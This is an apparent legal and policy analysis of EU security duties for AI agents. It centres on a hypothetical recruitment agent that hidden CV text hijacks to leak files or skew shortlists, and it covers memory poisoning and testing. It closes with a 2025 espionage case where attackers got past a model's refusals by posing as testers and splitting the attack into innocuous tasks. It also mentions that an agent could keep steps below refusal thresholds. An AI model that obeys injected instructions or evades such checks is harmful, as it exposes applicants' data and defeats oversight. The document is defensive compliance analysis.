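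Kaptein and colleagues also suggest a rule that an agent must check for personal data before it handles any, and present this as a way to address prompt injection under Article 15. The rule offers weak protection because a hijacked recruitment agent could run the check and then send the files anyway. The rules on outgoing messages would have to prevent that.

The paper lists many unsolved problems. Nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to turn the rules' scores into true probabilities. Many mild warnings can add up to a refusal, since ten rules that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40. An agent with a long memory might also learn to keep each step below the refusal threshold.

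The paper reports no experiments, and its reference implementation is a product of Kyvvu, the company where all three authors work. In that product, the agent calls the policy engine before each step. By the paper's own standard, this counts as enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call.

### From the lethal trifecta to the rule of two

A simpler approach is to never give an agent certain combinations of abilities. In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The theft of the applicants' files depended on this combination. Willison was sceptical of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, and advised users to avoid the combination. This is hard for people who assemble their own tools. He cites a GitHub connector that had all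 three on its own, because it could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish changes.

Meta turned this warning into a design rule in October 2025, borrowing the name from a policy for Google's Chromium browser project. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
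- It changes something or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which concerned only the theft of data. An agent that deletes files or makes payments has this property even if it sends no information out. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. Dongol's analysis shows that if an agent reads an untrusted e-mail before losing its sending tool, it can still leak whatever was in its memory at the start. The switch is therefore safe only if the agent begins with nothing sensitive in memory, including notes from earlier sessions.

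The AEPD adopted the rule in its February 2026 guidance, citing Meta's post as an example of how it has been reformulated for agents. The guidance describes the rule as a minimum threshold and says that an e-mail agent with all three properties and no supervision should not be allowed. It counts changes to the agent's own long-term memory as actions, which addresses the delayed attacks that Meta's examples leave out. It also treats the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity and says companies must also address data protection concerns, such as accuracy and using no more data than necessary.

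Meta says the rule targets the most serious consequences of injection and does not cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. These can still do significant harm, for example when an applicant misses out on a job because an agent's shortlist was manipulated.

### The recruitment agent with one property removed

The recruitment agent has all three properties. Removing the untrusted text would mean keeping CVs away from the model. Applicants could instead fill in a form with fixed choices for qualifications, experience and working hours, and the agent would see only those answers. Applicants could then no longer use hidden text to steal files or get a rival rejected, though they could still lie on the form. The supermarket would lose any information that doesn't fit the choices, including unusual careers and portfolios. Ordinary software could also sort the forms without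 an agent.

The firm could instead remove access to private data. The agent would assess each CV in a fresh session, with no memory and no access to other files, and another program would collect the scores. The agent's instructions would also have to leave out sensitive facts about the supermarket, such as salary limits. A hijacked agent could then send out little more than the CV containing the attack. However, the agent could no longer compare applicants directly or use notes from earlier applications. The AEPD's version of the rule may also exclude this option, because it bars an agent that reads untrusted text and acts automatically from accessing personal data, and a CV is mostly personal data.

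Removing the agent's ability to act is the restriction that leaves it most useful. The agent would read all the CVs and files and produce a shortlist with draft invitations, but it could not send messages, open web addresses, reject applications or write to its memory. The files would stay inside the company. A recruiter would have to start each step that follows, which adds little work because a recruiter makes the final decision anyway. The main remaining danger is that a doctored CV could distort the shortlist.

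The supermarket could recover some of the lost automation by having a separate program send the invitations after the recruiter approves the shortlist. That program should receive only applicant numbers, because a summary from the agent could contain an injected instruction.

### Where the safeguards fit in Articles 14 and 15

The two articles require effective human oversight and resilience against attack without naming particular designs, so the following matches are interpretations.

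| Safeguard | Provision it could help to satisfy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege in the tool interface | Article 15(5), resilience against third parties | Harm through permitted actions |
| Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Article 15(5), and Article 14(4)(a) on monitoring, if logs identify the agent | Attacks during an authorised task |
| Isolated execution and circuit breakers | Article 15(5), and Article 15(4) on robustness where they also contain errors | Damage inside the isolated environment |
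| Limits on outgoing data | Article 15(5), including confidentiality attacks if the term covers stolen files | Manipulated rankings |
| Confirmation by a person | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), on overriding and stopping the system | Routine approval, unless the design also meets Article 14(4)(b) on over-reliance |
| Separation of plan and data | Article 15(5) | False values and faulty policies |
| Path rules | Article 15(5), and Article 14 where they trigger approval | Uncalibrated scores and ways around the engine |
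| Rule of two | Article 15(5), and Article 14 where a person supervises all three properties | False or misleading answers |

Nannini and colleagues hold that an agent complies with the cybersecurity duty only if the tool interface makes forbidden actions impossible. The Act does not say this, but a firm that relied on written instructions to the agent would have difficulty calling its solution appropriate, because restricting the tool's functions is cheap and well understood.

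Kaptein and colleagues write that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It may not satisfy even the letter, because 160 requests a day would work against the requirement on over-reliance in Article 14(4)(b). The requirements in Article 14(4) also apply only as "appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues conclude that an action needs approval in advance only if the provider's risk assessment finds that it would otherwise carry an unacceptable risk.

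Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The software firm could leave the supermarket to choose who approves outgoing files. Nannini and colleagues favour limits on automation that deployers can adjust. But if the supermarket can switch off file approval entirely, the safeguard depends on a busy personnel department keeping it on.

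## Standards and tests for showing compliance

Articles 14 and 15 do not specify particular designs, so the software firm cannot tell from the Act alone whether its recruitment agent is secure enough to sell. EU product law usually relies on technical standards to supply this detail. The standard on AI cybersecurity was still a draft in December 2026, and even with a finished standard, the firm would have to run its own tests on the agent.

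### From a legal duty to a standard

The AI Act follows the same pattern as EU law on toys or lifts. The law contains only essential requirements, such as the appropriate level of cybersecurity in Article 15. The Commission then asks the European standards organisations for harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For AI, a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards.

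After reviewing a finished standard, the Commission can cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat a system built to the standard as meeting the corresponding requirements unless they can show otherwise. Smith warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that many people wrongly believe the standard itself creates the presumption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, a company may ignore the standards and interpret the Act on its own, but then it gets no presumption.

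The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers. The first AI Act standard to complete this route was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption for Article 17, the Act's quality management duty. The software firm could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still sell an agent that any hidden paragraph can redirect.

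### Who assesses the agent

Under Article 43, the software firm itself assesses the recruitment agent. Providers of systems for most Annex III uses follow a procedure called internal control, in which they check their own quality management and technical documentation without an outside assessor. The provider is also responsible for the EU declaration of conformity and the CE marking, according to a presentation by the AI Office's deputy director (Gross, in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*).

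Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess compliance. If a standard is missing, the maker of a face-recognition system may therefore have to hire an outside assessor, but the provider of the recruitment agent would not.

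AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own legislation requires. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus clarified that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require an outside assessment if that legislation lets manufacturers assess the product themselves using harmonised standards.

Self-assessment puts a lot of weight on the firm's own tests. A national authority may not look at them until after a theft.

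### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) by the European Parliament's research service. On 7 May 2026, the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, entered its enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication on 12 January 2027.

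Citation of prEN 18282 in the Official Journal would take longer. The enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026, and the Commission cited that standard nine months later. The German enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so at the same pace the Commission would cite it around April 2027. The software firm would then have seven to eight months before the high-risk rules apply.

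CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft passes its enquiry, they can skip the final vote and leave reviewers' comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 is among the six, its first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

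Outsiders have found this work hard to follow. In a case described by the European Ombudsman, a complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open.

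The enquiry text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is for high-risk systems, although companies can apply it to others. Its scope repeats the attacks listed in Article 15, and the text is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. According to the introduction, no provider can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

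The definitions would remove several of the doubts about how Article 15 applies to agents, at least for companies that follow the standard.

| Attack on the recruitment agent | Closest definition in the draft | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a CV | Indirect prompt injection | Exactly, since the definition covers instructions embedded in documents |
| Recruiter talks the agent into opening forbidden files | Direct prompt injection | Fits the wording, but the introduction refers to unauthorised third parties |
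| False note in the agent's memory | Data poisoning attack | Fits, because the definition extends to data used in retrieval |
| Theft of applicants' files | Model input theft | Fits once the agent has opened the files |
| Instruction-following without regard to the source | Model flaw | Probably fits, since a note mentions insufficient constraints on model behaviour |

The draft does not define agents. It groups the measures against each attack named in Article 15 under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Measures against prompt injection would most likely belong in a separate clause on generative AI, but that clause lacks these headings and takes up about one of the roughly twelve pages of measures.

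It is less certain how firmly the standard will require limits on an agent's tools. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could argue that mailbox permissions are conventional and fall outside it. But the draft defines a "control" as a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, which fits a restricted e-mail tool.

Nannini and colleagues are more definite, writing that prEN 18282 addresses where in a system's architecture to enforce permissions and explicitly flags open-ended code execution as a risk. However, they worked from confidential drafts of January 2026, and they say they deduced the expected requirements from the Act rather than reporting the draft text. They make a good case for what the standard should contain, but this is weak evidence of what it will contain. They also quote a report in which The Future Society predicted that the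 standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Two related drafts affect agent security. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18228, on risk management, requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify risks. That would distinguish an agent that sends messages by itself from one that only drafts them. The other draft, prEN 18229-1, was going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists these as three separate parts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the forecast date for the part on logging. This delay also matters because investigators need good logs to reconstruct a hijacking.

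### Certification under Article 42(2)

Article 42(2) also gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems that have a cybersecurity certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, if the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

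The first scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, adopted in 2024, uses the Common Criteria, an established method for evaluating products such as chips and smart cards. A certificate for the chip that stores the supermarket's encryption keys would not be evidence that the recruitment agent ignores hidden text. To help much with prompt injection, a scheme would have to test how agents handle untrusted material.

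For a buyer, a certificate is stronger evidence than a statement of conformity, which the manufacturer issues itself. It would also give the supermarket an outsider's opinion of the agent, which internal control does not provide.

### What a hijacking test should report

The testing clause of prEN 18282 has headings for attacker knowledge, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and when in a system's life testing is due. These topics matter because the supermarket would learn almost nothing from a bare claim that the agent "resists 99% of attacks".

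A convincing report would describe what the testers knew and had access to, for example only the application form, or the agent's instructions, the names of its tools and a copy to practise on. Since anyone can buy the recruitment agent, the firm should assume that an attacker has at least as much access as a customer. The report should also give the number of attempts in each scenario.

The tools and settings matter just as much, as the gap between Claude Mythos 5's coding and browser results showed. The firm would therefore need to list the connected tools and their permissions, and record whether memory, filters and human approval were switched on. For example, testing an agent without the e-mail tool does not show how it would behave for a customer who connects that tool.

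Connected agents also need to be tested together because an injected instruction can travel from one agent to the next. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system for classification if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines don't address testing, but the same approach makes sense there.

Finally, the report has to define what counts as a successful attack. If the firm counts only files that leave the company, a strict limit on outgoing e-mail can produce a perfect score even though the model follows every hidden instruction. Counting only the hidden instructions the model follows would leave out the protection the limit provides. The supermarket needs both figures, and a separate one for manipulated rankings.

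In a useful statement, the supermarket might read that testers with full knowledge of the agent's filters submitted 300 doctored CVs while the mailbox was restricted to registered addresses and memory was off. It might also read that no file left the company, but that the model tried to send a file in 9 cases and hidden text changed the shortlist in 12.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Even if no file left the company in 300 attempts, the true success rate may not be zero. Suppose the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

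(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The test is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1% per attempt. At that rate, 20 doctored CVs a year would lead to one theft every five years on average. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts when all of them fail, so the firm would need about 3,000 failed attacks to lower it to 0.1%. A single success in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

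If the testers wrote ten hidden paragraphs and tried 30 slight variations of each, the attempts would not be independent, because all the variations of a paragraph might fail for the same reason. At worst, the firm would have only ten independent results, and as many as 26% of such paragraphs could still work.

Even with a larger sample, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. A real attacker searches for an attack that works, as the researchers who broke most of the 12 published defences did, rather than picking at random from the testers' collection.

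Some safeguards do not need this kind of sampling. If the e-mail tool cannot attach files and takes its text from a fixed template, an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the code. The firm can then reserve its attack tests for what it cannot confirm by inspection, such as whether hidden text distorts the ranking.

### Changes after the assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

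Replacing the underlying model can affect compliance, since newer models are not more resistant in every respect. The firm could plan for this by specifying in its initial assessment which tests a new model must pass and what happens if it fails. A general statement that the agent will always use the latest model would be much less convincing, because nobody could assess the effect of each new model in advance. The firm also needs a contract that fixes the model version, because otherwise the laboratory could change the agent's behaviour without any change to the firm's own code.

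Adding a new tool is often easier to judge. Connecting the recruitment agent to the payroll system would give anyone who hijacks it access to salaries and bank details, so the connection is probably a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. If the supermarket makes the connection itself, it may legally become the agent's provider and have to arrange the new assessment. According to Mondaq, the original provider must then hand over the necessary technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

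Memory is the hardest case, because the agent's behaviour can change without anyone releasing a new version. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption, like the rule on learning systems in Article 15(4), may not apply to an agent that only saves notes. Nannini and colleagues list the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification among the compliance problems specific to agents.

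Ordinary note-taking could reasonably count as a planned change if the firm assessed the memory function, including how it responds to false notes. This would not cover notes that gradually rewrite the agent's task. The firm could reduce that problem by making notes expire and repeating its tests with a memory full of realistic entries.

The firm has an incentive to call every change minor, and under internal control no outsider reviews that decision at the time. But Article 15 applies throughout the agent's life, so even a change that isn't a substantial modification can leave the agent in breach. The safest course is to repeat the hijacking tests after every change of model or tools, even when the law doesn't require a new assessment.

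## Security duties for agents that are not high-risk

If the software firm sold a coding agent instead of a recruitment agent, Article 15 would normally not apply, even if the agent could change every server the supermarket owns. Other EU laws fill part of this gap, but lawmakers wrote them for other purposes, so whether they apply depends on how the agent reaches its users, what data it handles and which industry its deployer is in.

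### Intended purpose and actual permissions

Whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this purpose as the "only relevant determinant". The risk of hijacking, however, depends on what outside text the agent reads, and the damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions.

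Even the most restricted version of the recruitment agent is high-risk, although it can only read files and produce a shortlist, and a hijacker could not use it to send files out of the company.

An attacker can usually do far more with a coding agent. The one in the inventory by Nannini and colleagues runs tests, commits code to a repository and deploys software to a test environment. It connects to cloud infrastructure, a terminal and package managers, which download other people's code. Suppose the supermarket's developers ask a coding agent to fix a fault in the online shop. The agent looks up the error message and opens a public forum where a stranger recommends installing a package. If the agent installs it, the package runs with the agent's permissions and can copy the customer database's access keys.

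Classifying by purpose makes sense for many of the harms that Annex III addresses. An unfair CV screener harms applicants even if nobody attacks it. The provider also knows the purpose before the sale, whereas customers choose many of the permissions later. But classifying by purpose means the Act deals poorly with changes in permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay relatively stable over time. A customer who connects a coding agent to an online shop's live servers greatly increases the possible damage, but the agent normally stays in the same risk class.

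Some coding agents could still be high-risk. For example, Annex III includes safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, so Article 15 would apply to an agent whose provider intends it for that use.

### Exempt tools in sensitive areas

An agent can also avoid Article 15 while working in recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class if it does one of the following:

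- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions to be exempt, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), but it must not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database.

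Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of an exempt tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The tool reads the same CVs as a ranking agent, and if it also has an e-mail account and access to all applicants' files, hidden text in a CV could make it send those files to a stranger. The exemption depends on how much the tool influences hiring, so this access would not change whether it is exempt.

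Providers cannot get the exemption by splitting a recruitment agent into several harmless-looking ones, because the European Commission would assess the linked agents as one system. For example, an agent that extracts qualifications from CVs would lose its exemption if its output went to an agent that ranks applicants.

A genuinely separate tool that only arranges interviews could remain exempt. It might be easier to exploit than the ranking agent because it has to read strangers' replies and send messages.

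### General-purpose agents and bare disclaimers

Many agents have no single purpose. For example, an office assistant that reads e-mail, edits documents and browses the web can both summarise meetings and rank job applicants. Under the Commission's draft of 19 May 2026, such an agent's purpose depends on everything its provider has written about it, including contracts, usage policies and advertising.

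If this material presents the agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The European Commission applies this particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the agent can do. For example, it is feasible and reasonably foreseeable that an assistant that can read documents will be used to rank applicants.

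Under the draft, a provider cannot rule out recruitment use just by prohibiting it in the terms of service if its examples or general presentation still promote that use. The definition of intended purpose covers sales material as well as instructions, so an advertisement in which the assistant shortlists applicants is evidence that recruitment is an intended use, despite the prohibition. The provider would have to state the restriction clearly and concretely in all its material.

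DLA Piper considers this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and expects providers to struggle to rebut it. Many providers advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions.

The Court of Justice might not go as far as the Commission. Article 25(1)(c) covers companies that change the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, which implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk. On the Commission's reading, these would mainly be systems whose providers had properly excluded the listed uses, so Article 25(1)(c) would still apply, but to fewer systems. A provider could also point out that Article 3(12) refers to a "specific context", and that an advertisement for a general assistant may not specify one.

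The difference between intended use and misuse can also depend on what the provider excludes. Wilson Sonsini notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of an agent's intended purpose. Ranking job applicants is an intended use of an assistant if the provider leaves recruitment open. If the provider consistently excludes recruitment, a customer who ranks applicants anyway is misusing the assistant and may take on the provider's duties by changing its purpose.

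A provider could take its assistant out of the high-risk class by rewriting its advertising and terms, without removing any of the assistant's permissions. Customers would then have fewer legal safeguards, even though the agent would be just as exposed to attack.

The guidelines were apparently still a draft on 12 November 2026, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described them as one. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Once adopted, the guidelines will still not bind the courts.

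### Agents as products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest equivalent to Article 15 for agents outside the high-risk class. It covers products with digital elements, meaning software or hardware and any remote data processing the product needs for one of its functions. The Act applies if the product's intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. A coding agent that developers install on their computers is normally covered, whatever its purpose.

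Nannini and colleagues mention the Cyber Resilience Act for coding agents whose code ends up in products with digital elements. A coding agent sold commercially can also be such a product itself. The manufacturer's duties don't apply to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Annex I sets out the law's essential requirements. Based on a risk assessment, the manufacturer must, among other things, choose secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access, limit the product's attack surface and reduce the impact of incidents. These requirements fit agents fairly well. For instance, giving an agent an unrestricted terminal enlarges its attack surface, and running it in an isolated environment reduces the damage if an attacker gets it to run a script.

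*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes the law as regulating a process rather than guaranteeing a secure result. Manufacturers must document vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, test regularly and distribute security updates during a support period. An agent provider would therefore have to keep securing its product after the sale, including when researchers find a new way to hijack it.

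The requirement that products come onto the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" is difficult to apply to agents. If it is read literally, hardly any agent that reads outside text could meet it. A strict reading of Article 15 raises the same problem.

Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the security company Alias Robotics, points out that the requirement depends on the risk assessment, and that a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. He does not examine whether prompt injection fits the law, but a provider could argue that a model's weakness is not exploitable in this sense if the agent has no tool through which an attacker could cause harm. This would be much harder to argue for a coding agent that can run any command.

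Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for Annex III. Products placed on the market before that date will have to meet its requirements only if their manufacturers substantially modify them afterwards. (The duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents started earlier.)

### Agents that run only on the web

The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an agent that people use only through a website. The Act covers remote data processing as part of a product, not as a service sold by itself. One of its recitals excludes websites that do not support a product's functions, and refers to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, for cloud services such as software used over the internet.

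A recruitment agent that runs on the firm's servers and that recruiters use through a browser is therefore probably outside the law. If the firm adds a desktop program, that program is a product, and the servers it needs for its functions can become part of the product. Different legal duties could therefore apply to two agents with the same model and tools if customers install only one of them.

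It is also unclear whether the underlying model counts as part of the product. Remote processing counts only if the manufacturer designed the software for it or is responsible for its development. A laboratory that sells a desktop agent running on its own model would probably have to include the model's servers in its assessment. A firm that rents the model could argue that it is using another company's service, but it would still have to consider the risks that service creates for its product.

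In *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the European Commission announces practical guidance for manufacturers and developers. As with the AI Act, only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### The link between the two acts

Some agents are both products with digital elements and high-risk AI systems, such as a recruitment agent sold as a desktop program. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats such an agent as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if all of these conditions hold:

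- The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the requirements in Part II of that annex.
- The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product reaches the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The condition on the declaration means the firm cannot ignore attacks specific to AI. If it checks its program for ordinary coding errors but never tests it with a doctored CV, it will struggle to demonstrate the required level of protection. Article 12 also does not change the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

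The firm would normally follow the AI Act's assessment procedure, which for a recruitment agent is internal control. For certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical, that act's stricter procedures apply to cybersecurity instead.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not extend Article 15 of the AI Act to agents that are not high-risk. The provider of an ordinary coding agent has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, but does not have to show the level of protection required by Article 15.

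### Missing standards and browsers with agent functions

The essential requirements are broad, so providers would benefit from a standard written for agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards organisation ETSI is developing 17 standards for particular kinds of product, including operating systems, browsers, firewalls and routers, but they do not mention one for AI agents.

A browser with agent functions reads pages written by strangers and may act in accounts where the user is already logged in. The draft browser standard, EN 304 617, reportedly excludes such browsers.

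Even if the final version keeps that exclusion, these browsers will fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a standard cannot change the scope of a law. However, the exclusion could make compliance more expensive. The act lists browsers as important products, and manufacturers can generally assess them without an outside body only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme that covers the requirements. If none of these covers a browser's agent functions, its manufacturer might need an outside assessment.

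### Personal data and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many agents. Article 32 requires organisations that process personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The main responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, also have security duties. The supermarket is normally the controller when it uses the recruitment agent, and the software firm is a processor if it hosts the applicants' files.

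The GDPR's security duties apply whatever the agent's risk class under the AI Act, and whether or not customers install it. They cover both the tool that organises CVs and a coding agent that can open the customer database. The GDPR does not apply to an agent that never handles personal data, even if that agent can damage servers.

There is also relevant case law, unlike under Article 15. In a 2023 judgment on the hacking of Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. If applicants' files were stolen, the supermarket would therefore need records of how it limited the agent's permissions and tested its safeguards. Stating that no complete defence against prompt injection exists would not be enough.

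The Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guidance gives some idea of what such measures might be. Its recommendations on expiring permissions, human approval and the rule of two are based on data protection law, so they are relevant to an office assistant as well as a recruitment agent. They are not separate legal duties, but a company that ignored them without good reason might find it harder to defend its choices.

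The Dutch data protection authority issued a more direct warning in the same month. It advised against using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and similar experimental agents on systems containing sensitive or confidential data. Such agents can have access to private files while also reading text from strangers. If their developers do not supply them commercially, the Cyber Resilience Act may do little to improve them, which leaves much of the responsibility with the organisations that install them.

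The GDPR generally exempts people who use an agent for purely personal activities, but it applies to companies that process their data to provide the agent.

### Critical sectors, finance and liability

NIS2 requires many medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors to manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. These organisations include energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers. A covered company would have to consider how an agent could endanger its systems, even if the agent only writes code. The supermarket chain is less clearly covered, because the food sector in NIS2 includes wholesale distribution and industrial production rather than ordinary retail.

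Banks, insurers and other financial firms have more detailed duties under DORA, the EU regulation on digital operational resilience, which has applied since January 2025. They must manage IT risks, test their systems and set security terms in contracts with technology suppliers. A bank's invoice agent would fall under these rules as part of the bank's IT systems. DORA does not prescribe a test for prompt injection, so the bank has to include that threat in its own risk assessment.

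The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether installed or used through the cloud. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A third party's attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage.

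However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. If a hijacked personal assistant destroyed someone's family photographs, the owner could claim compensation if the assistant was defective. A company could not claim under the directive for destroyed business data. A job applicant would not have a claim under it merely because a hijacked agent leaked her CV or caused her to lose out on a job, though she might have one under the GDPR or other laws.

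### Security duties for three agents

The table assumes that companies in the EU use all three agents at work and that their providers sell them commercially.

| Law | Recruitment agent used only through a website | Coding agent installed on developers' computers | General office assistant with a desktop program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 if the agent ranks applicants | Usually does not apply | Applies from 2 December 2027 under the draft guidelines, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses |
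| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably does not apply | Applies from 11 December 2027 | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Applies now | Applies now if the agent handles personal data | Applies now if the assistant handles personal data, as most do |
| NIS2 and DORA | Depend mainly on the deployer's sector and size; NIS2 may also cover the provider as a cloud service | Depend mainly on the deployer's sector and size | Depend mainly on the deployer's sector and size |
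| Revised Product Liability Directive | Rarely helps, since leaked files and lost jobs are not covered damage in themselves | Rarely helps with business losses, but may cover injury or damage to private property | May also cover private data that the assistant destroys |

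## Deliberate misuse and the duties of model providers

These laws mostly protect an agent and its users from outsiders. To prevent deliberate misuse, such as a user ordering a coding agent to break into a hospital's network, the AI Act relies mainly on the company that supplies the model.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of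 the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

According to Anthropic, the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking into it. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

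Several security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the agents had worked so independently. They also complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that others could use to check its account or look for the same attackers. Gardhouse and colleagues write only that the group "reportedly" used Claude in this way.

The percentage is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. The company bases it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but gives no calculation. It can see only what happened on Claude, so the total would omit anything the attackers did by hand or with another company's model. The agents also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so some of their work was worthless. The basic story is easier to believe because it involves an embarrassing failure of Anthropic's own safeguards.

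### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate "when evaluated in isolation", and the agent handling it did not see the purpose of the whole attack.

Better refusal training can only partly solve this problem. Many companies pay specialists to attack their systems much as a criminal would and report the weaknesses. The main difference is that the owner has agreed to the test, which a model usually can't confirm from the request. If the model refused every task that might help a criminal, it would be of little use to the people who defend networks.

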